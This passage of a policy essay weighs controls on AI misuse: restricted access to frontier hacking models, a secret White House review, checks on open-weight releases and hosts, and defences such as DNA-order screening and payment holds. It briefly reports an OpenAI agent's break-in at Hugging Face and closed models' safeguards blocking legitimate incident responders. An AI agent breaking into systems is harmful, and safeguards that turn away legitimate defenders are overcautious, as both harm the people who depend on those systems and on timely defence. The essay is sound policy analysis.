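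Nobody has yet shown that break-ins fell after access was restricted. Mythos and Fable are absent from Anthropic's published hacking cases, but that may be because attackers didn't need them. A fairer test would compare later attacks on software that Glasswing members had scanned with attacks on similar unscanned software. If the scanned software suffered fewer attacks through the kinds of flaws Mythos finds, the head start would have been worthwhile.

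Critics worry about who decides which organisations get access. A few of the world's largest companies got Mythos Preview first, including some that sell security products to everyone else. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Z.ai benefits commercially from that argument, but Anthropic's own estimate of how many organisations need such tools supports part of it.

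The directive showed that a government can use the same power without explaining itself publicly. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, predicted that companies would compete for political favour instead of for customers. Anthropic had particular reason to worry. Bove points out that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have to consider whether the government might switch off its best products again.

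Voluntary restraint also leaves a lot to the company's discretion. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices at a leading laboratory pressure competitors to adopt them, and acknowledges that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Pausing public release does little to reduce that lead if the company's own researchers keep using the withheld model. Anthropic has limited internal use of one such model and plans to try waiting two weeks before using new models to help train their successors. Both steps address this concern more directly than the release pause does.

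There is better evidence that Project Glasswing helped than that the June directive did. Glasswing gave defenders a tool that attackers mostly lacked, and they used it to fix real flaws. The directive took that tool away from defenders for a reason outsiders could not check, while attackers could still use everything else on the market. But Glasswing's benefits went first to organisations that Anthropic had picked, and the project still reached only a tiny fraction of those that needed help.

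Some of those benefits can spread without wider access to the model. Since September, Anthropic has used Mythos 5.1 to run Claude Security, its code-scanning product. Customers receive a list of flaws in their own code and suggested patches for a person to review, but can't direct Mythos to attack someone else. A small company can therefore get much of the defensive help without joining the vetted group, although it still depends on Anthropic to provide it.

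## Where controls could sit: the strongest models, open releases, or the points where harm occurs

Project Glasswing gave about 200 organisations a head start because one company chose to hold back a model. Governments are now deciding whether to make such restrictions routine and whether to control open-weight releases. Another option is to concentrate on the places where misuse causes harm, such as hospital networks, banks and companies that sell DNA.

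### Controls on the strongest models

Restricting the strongest models only delays misuse. AISI argues that the delay is still valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare, although it considers the current delay for hacking, four to seven months, short. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defences.

The value of a head start depends on how quickly repairs reach the machines that need them. Suppose defenders get a frontier model today and an open-weight model matches it L days later. The defenders take s days to scan their software and p days to write a patch. After that, half of the remaining unpatched machines install it every h days. When the open-weight model arrives,

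share of machines still exposed = 2^(−(L − s − p)/h)

The table assumes 30 days for scanning and 14 days for patching, the average Anthropic found for serious flaws. A six-month (182-day) lag then leaves 138 days for installation. The two installation speeds are invented. The faster one might suit a browser that updates itself, and the slower one might suit hospital equipment that someone has to take out of service to update.

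| Lag | Still exposed if half of machines update every 30 days | Still exposed if half update every 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 16% | 74% |
| 6 months | 4% | 59% |
| 12 months | Under 0.1% | 29% |

A six-month lag is nearly long enough for machines that update quickly but far too short for slow ones. Doubling the lag to a year would still leave 29% of the slow machines exposed. If their owners instead halved the number of unpatched machines every 60 days, 20% would be exposed after six months. For slow updaters, installing patches faster can therefore reduce exposure more than another six months of restriction.

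Real defenders may do worse than those in the example, because they have many flaws to fix at once and the queue can grow suddenly. Uren reported in July that the Linux kernel project had disclosed 442 flaws in three days, probably found with AI tools, though nobody had confirmed that. Attackers can also work backwards from a published patch, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, instead of waiting for the open-weight model to catch up, as the example assumes.

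The main objection is that such controls cover too few models to contain a dangerous ability for long. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". A government can follow frontier progress by watching the few developers with the largest computing clusters. But the ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed capability, and it gets cheaper every year after someone first achieves it.

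Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI misuse would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time. By the same reasoning, limits on chip exports can reduce the number of organisations able to train a frontier model, but they can't stop someone from putting eight graphics cards in a basement.

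Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan add a political objection in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and eventually ordinary paid access, probably through licences. They compare this with the American government's attempt to control encryption, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and officials later undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that if society relied on restriction alone, one breakthrough that made training cheap could remove its main defence.

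These arguments are strong against permanent restriction but much weaker against a short delay. Toner supports limited efforts to delay when a capability becomes widely available, and values the current practice of keeping the newest models private for a while. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone will use that time, and what honest users lose while they wait.

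Some people reply that the frontier is still what matters, because a better model can defend against attacks made with a weaker one. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. In the worked example, though, a better model shortens only the scanning and patching stages. It doesn't help a hospital that can't take its equipment offline to install the patch.

### The White House framework

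In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a mild version of this approach. It directed national security agencies to create classified tests for models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks. According to Insurance Journal (2026), developers submit models voluntarily, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones may go through the review. The directive that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that same month was mandatory.

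In late June, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios reported at the time that infighting in Washington and confusion in the industry about how to measure the risk were slowing the response.

On 4 August officials presented the finished framework to companies in closed meetings. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either. The government can review such a model for 30 days before release, in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to hand over versions close to the final product.

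The review may give some defenders extra time, but Axios found it unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access or whether foreign governments would qualify. Defenders outside the review could lose time. If it delays a model's public release by 30 days while an equally good open-weight model still arrives on schedule, a hospital waiting for the public release has five months to prepare rather than six. In the worked example, the share of slow-updating machines still exposed then rises from 59% to 66%.

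The framework left out open-weight models, and nothing in it restricts them after release. The White House did not explain why. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons: anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, which would make a safety review largely ineffective, and the administration wants American companies to build more open models to compete with Chinese ones. The second reason has good support. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reports that on the day of the meetings, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice. He also argued that any conventional regulation would be out of date within 48 hours.

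The first reason is less convincing. If users can remove the safeguards, testers can also remove them before release and measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI did much the same with gpt-oss.

A voluntary American review could not have covered the best open-weight models anyway, because they are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". But the review could have covered American developers such as Amazon, which released Ergo four months later. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thought the exemption could also help Chinese open-source companies, which the administration probably did not intend.

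A day after the meetings, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, reported that under the plan the framework could include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

That condition could defeat the purpose of the extension. If "frontier" means the best models of the day, an open-weight model six months behind never qualifies, even though its release ends the preparation time. A fixed threshold, such as the ability to build a working exploit for a current browser, would cover the model whenever it was released. It would also cover a series of releases that each add only a little risk. The government's benchmark might already work this way, but outsiders can't check because the test is classified.

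Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues for some of this secrecy, since a detailed public test of hacking ability could help criminals judge and improve their own systems. But the government has kept both the test questions and the rules secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft before the August meetings, while companies without an invitation could not find out what the framework required. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the text published. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Mitchell that nobody has a good understanding of what would get a model into trouble.

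The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Two weeks later, Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that the administration had asked the two companies to keep models from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems. If the companies agree, American defenders will get a longer head start and British defenders a shorter one. British and American hospitals run much of the same software, so finding flaws early in Britain could help both countries.

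### Controls on open releases

The best argument for stricter checks on open-weight models is that developers cannot take the weights back once they publish them. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which developers publish a model's weights only if they have credible evidence that they can reduce its risks enough. Companies can now publish models that others would consider too dangerous to release.

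Such a system could exempt most open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. A rule for the most capable models need not burden someone who publishes a small model for sorting email. But size is only a rough guide to danger, so the rule would have to depend on test results.

Governments have mostly tested open-weight models too late to affect their release. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model became available to download. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular evaluations, including of Chinese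 models. Governments can still use late tests to warn defenders and customers, but they can change what criminals get only by testing a model before its release.

Another option is to filter the training data. A developer can leave out documents about making viruses more dangerous, for example, so that the model never learns the material and fine-tuning can't uncover it. A determined user can put some of it back by supplying the documents or training the model on them, but they need to know what to look for, which many novices don't. Filtering suits biology better than hacking because the most dangerous biological knowledge is fairly specialised, while a model needs largely the same knowledge to write an exploit as to repair a program, and customers pay for models that can repair programs.

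Developers can also release a model in stages, giving it to defenders first. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 showed that a Chinese company may do this voluntarily. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the episode gave both sides of the debate some credibility. Two weeks is less than a third of the 44 days that scanning and patching take in the worked example. A three-month stage would leave 46 days after that for installation, which would protect about 65% of fast-updating machines but only 16% of slow ones.

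After an open release, the most practical control is on hosting companies, because few people own enough hardware to run the largest models. A host can see its customers' requests, filter them and ban abusers, much as the developer of a closed model can. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) lists mistakes by distributors, as well as by developers and governments, among the things that could contribute to an attack.

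Hosts don't do much of this work yet. According to a Just Security article, Microsoft is the only major cloud provider to have publicly claimed that it specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft's documentation now says that the company has not evaluated models it doesn't sell directly, and leaves evaluation to the customer. The article proposes national testing standards that cloud companies would adopt voluntarily at first and that government contracts could later require. In 2025 the Trump administration considered a tougher rule, under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches.

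Moonshot already has some control over large hosts. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot if their revenue exceeds $20 million a year. Moonshot could make monitoring for misuse a condition of that agreement.

An offender can avoid these checks by renting bare machines and installing the model, or by using a host in another country. The first method is hard to prevent without letting cloud companies inspect their customers' private work. Duties on hosts would therefore mainly stop people without much skill or patience. They would also become less effective as smaller models caught up, since people can run those on a home computer without a host.

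### The objections to restricting open releases

Foreign developers are the biggest practical difficulty. Suppose a government can delay a release by a month for testing. The delay is worthwhile if

p × d × H > B

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, d is the chance that testing reveals it, H is the harm that blocking the model would prevent, and B is the benefit that honest users lose during the month. If p is 2% and d is 50%, the harm must be more than 100 times a month's benefit.

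If the model would cause harm evenly over three years, but a foreign developer publishes an equally good one after three months, blocking the first model prevents only a twelfth of the harm. The total harm would then have to exceed 1,200 times a month's benefit to justify the same delay. In early December 2026, the best American open-weight model was well behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on general ability. Blocking it would have denied criminals very little, unless it had a skill that the Chinese models lacked.

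Banning Chinese models in the United States would not solve this problem. Just Security points out that a ban can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The article suggests that the Commerce Department could stop American companies from hosting particular Chinese models, as it stopped sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. That might address the concerns raised in the article about insecure code and Chinese propaganda in business software. It would do much less to prevent crime, because the companies that obeyed would mostly be honest ones.

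China can regulate its own developers, and in October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Beijing could therefore influence whether a company publishes its next model, but the controls would not cover models already released. Uren had predicted in July that the run of powerful open releases was ending, partly because the Chinese government would not tolerate models that anyone could use to cause chaos. Moonshot nevertheless published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the ministry's proposal.

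The other objection is that restrictions take useful tools away from defenders and researchers. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, an open model, to investigate July's break-in by an OpenAI agent, because the closed models' safeguards could not distinguish its investigators from attackers. The company ran the model on its own machines, sent none of its sensitive data elsewhere, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* presents the case as reversing the frontier laboratories' account, in which open models enable attacks and well-guarded closed models defend against them.

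The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, believes the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated and said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He also thinks attackers move faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't.

Papadatos has the better argument about the average defender. Hugging Face employs AI specialists and could set up a large model during an emergency, which very few hospitals could do. Delangue is right that safeguards obstructed a legitimate defender when it mattered, but publishing the weights isn't the only remedy. Closed developers could approve incident responders in advance, as they already do for some security work. Investigators would still have to send sensitive files to an outside company,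 which they can avoid by running an open-weight model themselves. Some safety research also needs access to the weights, as AISI says of part of its own work.

Companies are also adding safeguards that are separate from the model itself. Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, and Cisco released models that look for flaws in code. An honest company can add a filter like Shieldstral to an open-weight model to keep its customers from misusing it, but a criminal running the same model will leave the filter out.

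### Controls where the harm occurs

Controls at the point where harm occurs keep working when the model behind an attack becomes free, which is their main advantage over controls on models. A bank can delay a suspicious payment without knowing which model cloned the caller's voice. The same is true of a company that checks who is ordering DNA, or a hospital that keeps its backups where an intruder can't delete them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) urged governments to pay more attention to such controls, as a crucial complement to limits on what AI systems can do.

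Toner connects them to the lag through what she calls an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. It resembles AISI's preparation time but can begin earlier, as soon as someone can clearly forecast a dangerous capability. If a reliable forecast came six months before the frontier model and the open-weight model came six months after, defenders would have a year. In the first six months they could train staff, replace old equipment and plan how to recover from an attack, though they couldn't yet use the model to search for flaws.

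For cybersecurity, Toner suggests teaching the operators of power grids and similar systems about the attacks they are likely to face, and building the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive software. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the precedent of automatic tools that search for software flaws far faster than any person and have been free to download for years. Defenders benefited greatly from these tools because they had better access to their own systems and paid for much of the tools' development. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that early internet worms briefly upset the balance between attackers and defenders so badly that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

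Some of the most useful measures have nothing to do with AI. In July, Uren's newsletter described a hacker who entered Romania's land registry with valid login details, tried and failed to extort money, then wiped the whole database and its backups. Property sales stopped across the country. Better login checks might have kept the hacker out, and an offline backup would have limited the damage, whatever tools the hacker had.

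Arrests can help for the same reason. The US Justice Department has linked Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly young hackers, to over 100 break-ins and more than $100 million in ransom payments. Security companies estimated in 2025 that only two to four people ran most of its projects. British courts sentenced two leading members to five and a half years each in July 2026. If AI agents let more people run such projects, police will have to arrest more people to get the same effect.

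In biology, the most promising place for controls is at the companies that make DNA to order. They can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. *ABC-Bench* showed that models are already good at disguising sequences. This makes identity checks especially useful, because a disguised sequence doesn't help an impostor pass them. If 19 of 20 suppliers screen their orders, an attacker who knows which one doesn't can still buy from it, so a law that covers every supplier would be much more effective than a voluntary scheme that covers most of them. Toner points to the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, but President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

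Screening can be useful even if it doesn't catch everything, because an attacker still needs equipment and laboratory skill. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to try to get past the controls, so that suppliers can find the gaps before attackers do. Toner adds stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and vaccines that work against many related viruses. These would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money wouldn't be wasted if nobody ever misused AI in this way.

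Payment controls can prevent more fraud than limits on models can. Cloned voices already fool listeners about 80% of the time, so keeping all further improvements from criminals would protect at most one in five of the people whom a perfect clone would fool. A bank would prevent more losses if it held large payments to new recipients for a day and persuaded a third of those customers to call their relative back. The holds would also delay honest customers, so the bank would need to choose carefully which payments to hold.

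Sexual images are easiest to control at the popular services. X cut back Grok's image editing within weeks, and app stores, search engines and payment companies can make a "nudification" service hard to find or pay for. The EU's AI Act has banned such apps since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It is too new for its effects to have been measured, but it will probably work best against companies with customers or assets in Europe and worst against someone running an adapted open-weight model at home. Still, the Grok scandal suggests removing convenient services could prevent a lot of harm even if the capability remains freely available.

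The strongest objection to relying on these measures is that they require thousands of organisations to act, and many of them are slow or poor. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work, because it requires new laws, money and cooperation between agencies. Restrictions on AI companies are easier to impose and put the burden on the businesses that create the risk. Toner also worries that society may not adapt in time if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, and she doesn't "particularly like our chances" in that case.

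Slow adaptation is a good reason to restrict a model and gain time, but only where some lag remains. The table compares the main harms on that basis. Its capability column draws on the experiments and cases in earlier sections, and several entries are judgments rather than measurements.

| Harm | Capability it needs | Lag that remains | Control that can still reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting new flaws in well-defended software | At or near the frontier | About 4 to 7 months | Vetted access to the strongest models while defenders patch; tests before open releases |
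| Breaking into poorly defended organisations | A good agent, which open-weight models can now probably provide | Little or none | Faster updates, better login checks, offline backups, monitoring by hosts |
| Biological attack by a novice | Unknown, and laboratory skill as well as a good plan | Too little evidence to estimate | Filtered training data, tests before release, screening of DNA orders and customers |
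| Text scams | Baseline | None | Payment delays, account bans, arrests |
| Propaganda | Baseline, plus an audience | None | Removal of fake accounts, exposure of the operators |
| Voice fraud | Baseline | None | Call-backs, payment delays, consent checks by commercial voice services |
| Sexual images made through popular apps and platforms | Baseline | None | The EU ban, app stores, payment companies, the platforms' own filters |
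| Sexual images made at home | Adapted open-weight models | None | Criminal law, removal of images and of models that imitate real people |
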